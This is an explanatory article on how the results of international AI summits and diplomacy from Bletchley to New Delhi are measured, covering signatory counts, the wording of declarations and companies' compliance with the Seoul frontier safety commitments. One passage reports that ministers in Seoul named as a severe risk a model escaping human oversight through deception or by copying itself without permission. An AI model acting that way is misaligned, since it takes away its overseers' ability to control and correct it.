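# How the results of international AI summits and diplomacy are measured

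## The AI summits and what they produced

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), attended by heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers. The first was held at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and the next is in Geneva in June 2027. Each of the four summits so far ended with a declaration, a joint text that states endorse but that isn't legally binding. Some also produced company pledges, a scientific report or new public bodies. By 2026 the G7, the United Nations, China and the United States were all running their own AI meetings. Whether this diplomacy has achieved anything depends a good deal on how one measures it, and every measure starts from the record of who met and what they agreed.

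| Meeting | Date and place | Main products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Summit | 1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park | Bletchley Declaration; plan for testing models before release; commission for a scientific report |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024, Seoul and online | Seoul Declaration; ministerial statement; company safety commitments |
| AI Action Summit | 10–11 February 2025, Paris | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; public interest AI platform |
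| AI Impact Summit | 18–19 February 2026 (leaders' days), New Delhi | New Delhi Declaration; several voluntary charters and platforms |
| G7 summit | 15–17 June 2026, Évian | Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors |
| Second Pax Silica summit | 25–26 June 2026, Washington | Joint statement on AI opportunity; ten new partners |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 6–7 July 2026, Geneva | Debate among all UN members; first report of the UN scientific panel |
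| World AI Conference | 17–20 July 2026, Shanghai | Agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization |
| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027, Geneva | Still to come |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government under Rishi Sunak called the first summit. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives its purpose as "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. About 150 people came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union (EU) agreed the Bletchley Declaration. In the UK government's text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic,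 harm" from the strongest models. They set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write domestic policies that fit them.

On the second day, a smaller group met without China. Ten countries, the EU and the leading Western developers agreed that governments should have a role in testing the next models before release, a plan recorded in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, the first government body to test advanced models and study their risks. The countries present also backed a report on the state of the science, to be led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

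South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit, with safety, innovation and inclusivity as its stated goals. The leaders met only by video link, as The Korea Herald reported in *AI Seoul Summit adopts declaration on safe, innovative, inclusive AI*. That day, ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration, which has an annex about linking the safety institutes in an international network. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement. They planned to decide by the Paris summit when a model's risks should count as severe. Both texts are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China took part in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but it is not among the countries listed for either text.

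Sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments are voluntary public promises, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Each company promised, among other things, to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it tests its strongest models for severe risks and what it does if it finds them.

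The French hosts dropped "safety" from the title and called their meeting the AI Action Summit. They co-chaired it with India and invited far more people. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts attendance at over 1,000, from more than 100 countries. It gives a cap of 100 people for Bletchley, where the British chair counted about 150. The programme covered investment, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries, and France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the closing statement; the United States and the United Kingdom declined. The products named in the statement were a platform and incubator for "public interest AI", an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories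 on AI and jobs. Bengio's team had published the first full International AI Safety Report the week before the summit.

India then held the first summit of the series in the Global South. The hosts wanted a consensus on advancing AI "in an inclusive and responsible way", as the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) put it. They organised the programme under seven pillars, or "chakras", from workforce skills to energy efficiency. About ninety states and organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, this time including the United States and the United Kingdom. In the text, published by the Indian government as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), they took note of a charter on spreading access to AI resources, a shared collection of successful uses of AI, and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks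 for trustworthy systems. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), a DFRLab commentary by Konstantinos Komaitis, puts investment pledges at some $250 billion.

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Its government has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of preparations. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit and host the 2028 summit, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit*.

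The summits' name, theme and guest list have changed with each host. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, described an "improvised sequence of summits" and recommended a more formal structure. Comparisons between summits have to allow for differences in what the hosts were trying to achieve.

### The other forums

The G7 brings together the leaders of seven large industrial democracies and the EU. At Évian, in France, the wars in Iran and Ukraine took up most of the meeting, and the leaders discussed AI on the last day. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined a working lunch on the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI (Chan 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). A week earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its two most advanced models from all customers to comply with a US order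 barring foreigners from using them, which made access to American AI a common concern. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. The lunch produced nothing binding. The leaders discussed common principles on access but did not agree on a joint declaration about it, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that several democracies would start building a platform for cooperation (Newswav, *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*).

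The leaders did adopt nine other texts at Évian. AI figures mainly in one of them, the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), which covers chatbots, social media and AI-generated abuse images. The leaders left out the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own code of conduct for AI developers, although officials had updated its reporting framework in May. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, mentions this omission and covers all of that summer's forums.

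The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the widest membership. A UN advisory body proposed the Dialogue and a scientific panel in September 2024, and the General Assembly approved both by consensus in August 2025 after months of negotiation. All 193 member states had a seat at the first session, in Geneva, and people from more than 170 countries came, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Over 1,500 written submissions preceded the session. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The scientific panel presented its first report and deliberately made no policy recommendations. The Dialogue's current mandate ends with its next meeting, in New York in May 2027.

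China holds the World AI Conference in Shanghai every year, combining industry exhibitions with a high-level meeting on governance. At the 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials also released an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security governance.

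Pax Silica, the American counterpart, has a narrower focus on secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined at the second summit, in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. A larger group, the United States and 34 other countries, signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for what it expected to be three agreements, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, for a system that would record where shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from and speed them through customs. The system will be tested at Panama's ports first, then extended to the other member economies if it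 works.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have also discussed AI directly, outside these forums. The public learns about such conversations mostly from readouts, the accounts that each government publishes.

### Why the texts do not bind, and how they come about

A binding agreement between states is a treaty. Governments take years to negotiate one, and many then need their parliaments to ratify it. A two-day summit with a new host each time is poorly suited to this. Komaitis points out that neither India nor the earlier hosts set out to produce binding standards, and the New Delhi text uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Several participants at Bletchley suggested that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course", and the UK government listed the idea among those for later meetings. Political opposition has grown since. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance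 Reveals* describes a September 2025 speech to the UN Security Council in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. A host who insisted on legal duties would very probably lose the United States as a signatory, and perhaps other countries.

One exception is the treaty on AI completed in 2024 by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The Shanghai agreement may be another, since a text that founds an organisation usually gives its members some obligations.

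Governments negotiate most of a summit's consensus text before the summit begins. The host circulates a draft, other governments object to particular phrases, and the host softens or cuts them until enough governments accept the text. Two drafts that EU officials sent to member states show how little remains for leaders to settle. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) dates from three days before the Paris summit and opens with "Participants from XX countries". Its first paragraphs are almost word for word the same as those in the version the Prime Minister of Canada later published. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026) dates from eight days before the New Delhi summit. It has a blank for the number of countries and lists the endorsers as A, B, C. Apart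 from these placeholders, the final declaration differs from the draft only in small corrections of spelling, grammar and punctuation.

At a summit, it is often uncertain who will sign. A government that dislikes the finished text can decline to sign it, as the American and British governments did in Paris. At the UN, the aim is a resolution that nobody opposes, so a reluctant government has more power over the wording. CSIS quotes a description of the resolution that set up the Global Dialogue as the "minimum common denominator".

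### Output, outcome, impact and baseline

An output is something a meeting produces, such as a declaration, a pledge, a new body or a report. An outcome is a change in what governments or companies do because of that output. Impact is the effect of the changed behaviour on the problem.

At Évian, the G7 leaders wrote that providers of chatbots "need to develop and apply safety settings by default for children and youth", as quoted in The CSR Journal's *India Joins G7 Push for 'Safety-by-Design' Rules to Protect Children Online*. That sentence is an output, completed on 17 June 2026. An outcome would be a chatbot company turning on protective settings for every young user because of the leaders' call, or a government passing a law that requires it to. An observer can check this by opening an account or reading the statute. The impact would be fewer children coming to harm in conversations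 with chatbots. Establishing that would require figures on such harm from before and after, and the number might not change, because children may lie about their age or use a service with no such settings. The leaders asked their ministers to assess progress by the end of 2026. Six months is enough time to look for outcomes but probably too little to see any impact.

Measured outcomes also depend on when they are checked. Four large developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. Almost six months later, three of them had yet to give the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. A later check of the same commitment could have given a different result.

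A baseline is what an observer compares the result with. In the stricter sense, it is what would have happened without the meeting. Suppose the chatbot company changes its settings in the autumn of 2026. It may have already planned the change, feared a lawsuit, or responded to the G7's digital ministers, who adopted principles on the same subject on 29 May, nineteen days before the leaders' call. The leaders can take credit only for the difference they made. Because nobody can observe what would have happened without their meeting, analysts have to estimate it from the timing, what companies outside the G7 did, or what the people involved say about their reasons.

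More loosely, a baseline is any standard for judging a result, such as the record of earlier meetings. John Kirton of the University of Toronto, who has counted G7 outputs for decades, compared Évian with earlier summits in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (2026). He found 182 commitments in the nine texts, 14 of them in the call on minors, which is above the average of 151 at the 51 earlier summits. The texts were shorter than average, at 9,161 words compared with 10,755 for the first 49 summits. They also had 15 affirmations of democracy and human rights, below the average of 33.

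## Declarations judged by their signatures and wording

The quickest way to judge a summit is to look at who signed its declaration and what the text commits them to. Reporters and campaigners usually do this within hours of the closing session. This method measures only output, and it misleads even about that more often than one would expect, because people count signatories in different ways and officials tend to describe the text they negotiated in stronger terms than it uses.

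### Counting the signatories

Official lists and announcements give these totals:

| Text | Countries | Of these, outside the EU | Organisations | China | US | UK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 | 22 | EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 | 7 | EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 | 22 | EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement | 58 | 31 | EU, African Union Commission | Yes | No | No |
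| New Delhi Declaration | 89 | 62 | EU, International Fund for Agricultural Development | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The term "signatory" is imprecise here, since the UK government lists the "countries represented" at Bletchley and India lists "endorsing" countries. New Zealand joined the Bletchley text in October 2024, bringing the number of countries to 29. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, also reports 29 countries, but its total includes the EU.

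China attended the Seoul summit but signed neither the leaders' text nor the ministers' text. The leaders' text came from the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU, who promised in it to "protect and promote democratic values", so China was unlikely to sign. Its absence from the ministers' text is harder to explain, since that text has no such phrase and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both signed it.

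The list of Paris signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 60 entries, covering 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Élysée, the French president's office, had issued a different list with 73 entries on the summit's last day. It includes Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, and its last fifteen entries are organisations, among them the UN, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* later gave a total of 63, counting 61 countries and the two regional bodies, while HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64. French officials had said that more countries could join in the hours after the event, so these figures were probably counted at different times.

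On 21 February 2026, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, a total of 88, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91, according to the Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). That makes 89 countries and two organisations.

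But 89 is also an interim total of all endorsers, countries and organisations together. The list in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) has 87 countries and the two organisations. It includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so officials very probably drew it up after Bangladesh had joined and before the other two had. Komaitis, of DFRLab, also uses 89 for the total of all endorsers. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure as "more than 90 countries", which wrongly counts the two organisations as countries.

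Most of these discrepancies are small, but the treatment of the EU matters more. The number of countries rose from 28 at Bletchley to 58 at Paris. Only six EU member states put their own names to the Bletchley text, because the EU represented all of them, whereas all 27 are on the Paris list. If the EU and its members count as one, the total rose only from 23 to 32. The larger increase came at New Delhi, where the total on the same basis was 63.

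The number of signatories also doesn't show which countries signed an earlier declaration but not a later one. Six of the 28 Bletchley countries are missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list can't show whether a missing government refused to sign, didn't attend or wasn't invited.

### The refusals in Paris

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, and their refusals became the news of the summit. Neither government explained itself at first, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Later that day a spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, told the Reuters journalists Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill that Britain would only join "initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". *What Comes After the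 Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports Britain's fuller explanation that the text offered too little practical clarity and did not deal properly with national security. RUSI can only guess at why the United States refused.

Britain's complaint about national security is a little odd, because a footnote in the Élysée's version of the statement limits it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", and Britain hosted the first of those summits.

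Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, blamed the statement's weak drafting, telling Euronews (2025) that "this weakness led countries not to sign". That fits part of the British explanation, but not both governments' decision a year later to endorse a New Delhi text that contained even less.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

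*The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues, proposes three tests for international agreements. Obligation is the degree to which a rule or commitment binds the states that accept it. Precision is how clearly the text defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how far the states have given a third party, such as a court or a secretariat, authority to interpret and apply the rules and settle disputes. A text can be high on one and low on another. For example, the Cold War arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union bound both sides to exact numbers of weapons, but no outside court could rule on a breach.

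A reader can apply the three tests to an AI summit declaration by checking its text for five things. A stated duty indicates obligation. Named risks, a deadline and a responsible party indicate precision. Any delegation would appear in a follow-up procedure.

| | Bletchley | Seoul (both texts) | Paris | New Delhi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe risks named | Yes: deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Yes: help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | No; only "risks of AI to information integrity" | No; only "potential security aspects" |
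| Duty stated | Weak: "we resolve to" | Weak: "we plan to" | Weak: "we will keep addressing" | Almost none: "we take note of" |
| Deadline | None, beyond meeting again in 2024 | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit | None | None |
| Responsible party | Governments for policy; developers for the safety of their models | Ministers, working with companies; safety institutes for testing methods | Founding members for the public interest platform; a network of observatories for jobs | None named |
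| Follow-up | Future summits | Next summit; further scientific reports | Four other conferences | "Continued cooperation" |

All four declarations are low on obligation, though not equally. Signatories that "resolve" to do something at least announce an intention, while in diplomatic usage those that "take note of" something acknowledge that it exists without supporting it. The New Delhi declaration uses "take note of" six times, for nearly every product of the summit.

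The declarations differ widely in precision. At Bletchley, governments named fields in which AI's risks worried them. Six months later in Seoul, ministers described abilities that a laboratory could test for. One was whether a model could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making chemical or biological weapons, and another was whether it could escape oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. The ministers also set the only real deadline in the summit series, for proposals on the point at which a risk becomes severe.

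Even that deadline was less binding than the UK government's announcement suggested. The announcement said countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". In the statement itself, which the Australian government reproduces, the ministers "plan to collaborate" on identifying thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". A minister could have signed that and produced no proposal without breaking any commitment. The agreed text is therefore a better basis than the press release for judging a summit by its wording.

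The declarations delegate almost no authority. The safety institutes and the scientific report inform governments but have no authority to judge them. In Paris, the signatories looked to conferences run by others, including the World AI Conference in Shanghai, to "follow up on our commitments". Hickok and colleagues found no framework for tracking promises from one summit to the next.

This comparison does not rank the summits. The first row favours Bletchley and Seoul because their hosts had set out to discuss severe risks. The table also has no row for new projects, which would make Paris and New Delhi look much better. The Paris signatories launched a platform with nine founding countries, and the Indian hosts presented a charter, several playbooks and various shared collections.

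The other limitation is that a declaration can leave out the most concrete part of what happened. The Paris signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use but gave no date for it. Climate Action reported that Fatih Birol, the head of the International Energy Agency, gave the date as 10 April 2025 in a speech.

### Whether signatures rise as content thins

Together, the two tables suggest that hosts may gain signatures by weakening the wording. The Bletchley and Seoul texts name severe risks and have fewer than 30 countries each. The Paris text doesn't name such risks and has 58 countries, and the New Delhi text, which has the least on duties and deadlines of the four, has 89. The New Delhi endorsers include Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, which is hard to imagine for a text with consequences.

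The evidence that thinner texts win more signatures is limited, because there are only five texts and the number of governments invited changed along with the wording. Every country represented at Bletchley agreed to the declaration there. The thinner Paris text had more signatories, but its 58 were only about two-thirds of the roughly 90 countries that, according to Dennis and colleagues, were invited.

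A more specific text can win agreement from more countries, as happened at the Seoul summit. Ten countries agreed to the leaders' declaration, which is general. The next day, 27 countries, including all ten of those, agreed to the ministerial statement, which is the most specific text in the summit series.

The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi one, which suggests that their support depended on which content the host removed, as well as how much. The Paris signatories referred to human rights law, gender equality and "avoiding market concentration", and reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI. None of this is in the New Delhi text. Its endorsers supported "industry-led voluntary measures" and respect for national sovereignty, which are much closer to Washington's stated position. These changes probably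 did more to bring the United States back than any general vagueness did, although neither government has given a reason that would settle the question.

Defenders of broad texts reasonably reply that a declaration everyone accepts gives later negotiators something to build on. Writing for DFRLab, Komaitis makes this case, calling the New Delhi text a "necessary diplomatic step" while regretting its lack of specific commitments. Dennis and colleagues argued before the Paris summit that preserving existing promises might matter more than strengthening them, because asking for too much too soon could drive governments away.

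One way to test this reply is to check whether each declaration builds on the previous one and makes it more specific. The Seoul text turned Bletchley's general worry about biotechnology into a description of a dangerous capability, with a date attached. In Paris, the signatories praised the two earlier summits and "note[d]" the voluntary commitments made there, but they did not return to risk thresholds. The New Delhi text mentions none of the earlier summits, nor the new UN panel and dialogue, an omission that Komaitis calls striking. So the argument has held in one of three cases, and Geneva will be the next test.

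### Who shapes the texts

A signature shows that a government accepted a text, not that the government or anyone else in the country helped write it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, credits India and the African Union with actively shaping the Paris results. But in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the ITU also counts over 100 countries with "no meaningful voice in AI governance". A count of signatories gives those countries the same weight as the ones that set the agenda.

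Civil society groups have complained about this at every summit since Paris. DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities* (2025) describes governments avoiding other participants on the first day in Paris and meeting behind closed doors on the second. Two delegates from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* that companies and the governments courting them were setting the real terms elsewhere, in private.

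The Indian hosts opened their summit to the public and recorded 600,000 participants. But Hickok and colleagues and Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, both report that the organisers kept civil society out on the day when heads of state and technology executives attended. The summit also coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which hosts invite more and more civil society groups to speak on panels but still leave them out of setting the agenda and making decisions.

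The timetable supports the critics. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, the member states had voted to endorse the Paris statement. Campaigners who spoke in Paris on the 10th could therefore have had little effect on its wording.

Any influence civil society had on the declaration had to come before the summit, and a working group on AI governance provided a channel for it. The working group met for seven months and included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, according to its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Holding ten of the 52 seats doesn't show that civil society changed any of the wording. Only a comparison of successive drafts with what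 each group had asked for could show that.

### Judging a summit against criteria published beforehand

Someone who judges a declaration after a summit can easily choose a standard that supports the verdict they already held. Some organisations avoid this by publishing their criteria beforehand. The month before the Paris summit, the research organisation GovAI published an article by Dennis and colleagues which said that, to succeed, France should secure the future of the summit series, obtain senior engagement from both the United States and China, and show progress on earlier promises while setting new targets.

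The first condition was half met when India emerged as the next host. Dennis and colleagues had wanted considerably more, including a regular schedule, a defined scope and hosts chosen two summits ahead. More than a year later, Hickok and colleagues still found no secretariat and no open process for choosing hosts.

Whether the United States and China both engaged depends on what counts as engagement. Both sent senior officials, Vice President JD Vance and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing. But the article's test also includes whether both governments committed themselves to something, and only China did.

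France did worst on the third. Bengio's scientific report came out on time, but RUSI describes how the organisers relegated discussion of it to "a back room" and companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The signatories set no new safety targets for companies, the report or the network of safety institutes.

This method is fairer than an improvised verdict, because the French government could have read the conditions in advance and nobody could change them afterwards. But the article gives no pass mark for any of the three, and the conditions reflect its writers' priorities, mainly safety. Other criteria produce different verdicts. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, had asked in *AI risk thresholds* for concrete steps on large-scale risks, centred on thresholds, and by that standard the Paris summit clearly failed. A commentary published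 on eTrade for all calls the same summit a success for moving from safety towards innovation and the public good, despite the modest statement and unfavourable press.

A larger exercise tried to take the criteria from the public. Between September and December 2024, several French institutions and The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, ran two open consultations in partnership with the summit. More than 11,000 citizens and over 200 expert organisations contributed, by the count of Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank. The main findings are in The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*, which sets out five priority areas, most of them with specific proposals:

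- **Governance:** international scientific cooperation on AI risks, and a real role for civil society and the Global South.
- **Safety standards:** a public report card on companies' commitments, and clear thresholds for oversight.
- **Education and work:** a global education initiative, and an international task force on disruption to jobs.
- **Environment:** a public ranking of AI systems by energy use, and mandatory efficiency standards.
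- **Public interest uses:** AI for healthcare, climate action and the fight against disinformation.

The Future Society's comparison of the summit with these priorities circulates as a single figure, 55% met. A percentage like that depends heavily on the scoring rule, as a rough scoring of the Paris statement against the five areas shows. The platform for public interest AI gets a full mark. Governance, education and work, and the environment get half a mark each because the signatories addressed them with weaker measures than people had asked for: support for a UN dialogue and panel, some observatories on jobs, and another on energy. Safety standards get no marks because there is no report card or threshold. The total is two and a half out of five, or 50%.

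The same statement's score falls from 55% to 20% if only full marks count, and rises to 80% if any response to an area is enough. The score could also change if a scorer weighted safety more heavily than education or marked each proposal separately. The 55% figure is therefore informative only with the list of items, the rule for partial credit and the weights.

The size of the consultation doesn't solve this problem, and it can make the score seem more authoritative than it is. The 11,000 citizens chose to take part in an open online exercise, so they may have been more interested in AI, or more worried about it, than the general public. The Future Society also led the expert consultation and then judged the result, so it had some stake in the priorities it was scoring. A stricter design would have one group set the criteria and weights before a summit and a separate group do the scoring.

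## Whether companies kept the promises made in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the easiest of the summits' results to check. The companies that signed them promised to publish a safety framework by a set date, and several research groups have since recorded which ones did and graded the frameworks. These groups often produce a compliance score, a number for how far someone kept a promise, calculated under a written rule. Depending on the rule, the score ranges from 75% under a lenient one to zero under a very strict one.

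A framework that a company wrote only because of the summit is an outcome of the summit, and so is a model release that the company delays or changes because of the framework. None of these scores measures impact, because the scorers don't test whether a better framework makes a company's models safer.

### What the companies promised

The companies made eight commitments in a text published by the UK government. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain how they chose those thresholds. They would also describe how they planned to keep risks below the thresholds and what they would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its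 risks back below the thresholds.

The other commitments are about accountability. The companies promised to keep investing in these methods, give named people responsibility for them, tell the public how they were carrying them out, and explain what part outsiders such as governments played in assessing risks. To demonstrate all this, each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

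The text gives companies considerable discretion. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight commitments. Companies can change their approach if they publicly explain why, and they can withhold information if sharing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. A company with much less capable models could therefore argue that it had nothing to assess, although it had still promised to publish a framework.

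The original sixteen were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The UK government updated its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. The additions of 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia brought the total to twenty.

### Counting the published frameworks

The simplest test is whether a company has published a framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps the list that most other researchers use. Its first comparison, in August 2024, covered the policies of three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, the month after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered twelve, and the December update covered the same twelve.

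That leaves eight signatories, though some writers count six. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six companies that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It puts IBM and Samsung in a separate note. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Whether those two kept the promise is open to interpretation, but neither document is clearly what the companies agreed to in Seoul.

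In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026), Zhang, Kodama and colleagues count all eight as having failed. The paper first circulated in November 2025 and appeared at a conference in June 2026. They note that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but that the problem is not specific to China, since the other five are based elsewhere.

The most recent count is still eight of twenty. It is based on METR's list from December 2025, so by late 2026 it is about a year old, and one or two of the eight may have published something since.

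The more important changes in 2026 were to existing frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's policy went from version 2.2 to version 3.4, with the first new version in February. In that version, according to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company pausing alone would not solve a collective problem. METR's policy director worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually without crossing a clear line. The tally of companies with published frameworks stayed the same, because Anthropic had one before and after the change.

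### Grading what the frameworks contain

The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, released a tracker grading the companies' compliance nine days after the deadline. It reported that ten of the original sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled all parts of the promise (The Midas Project, 2025). The ten included Mistral, which had no framework, and Meta and xAI, which each had one. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The graders found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete.

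Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, produced a much more detailed score for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. They took 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company defines, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. They gave each company one of seven marks, from 0% to 100%, on each criterion. A mark of 25% means that the framework partly addresses the point with few details, and 50% means that it has a structured approach with important gaps. Commitments worded as "we will" earned higher marks than those worded as "we may consider". They weighted the criteria by importance, gave equal weight to four broad areas of risk management, and published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 marks.

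The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Even the highest-scoring company could have reached 54% by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. This weakness is the most relevant to Seoul because the signatories had agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", and an outsider can't assess that when a threshold depends on an undefined word such as "severe".

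The next table combines these scores with METR's record, from December 2025, of which frameworks contain the elements closest to the central Seoul promises.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | SaferAI score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
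| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia (joined later) | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic (joined later) | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

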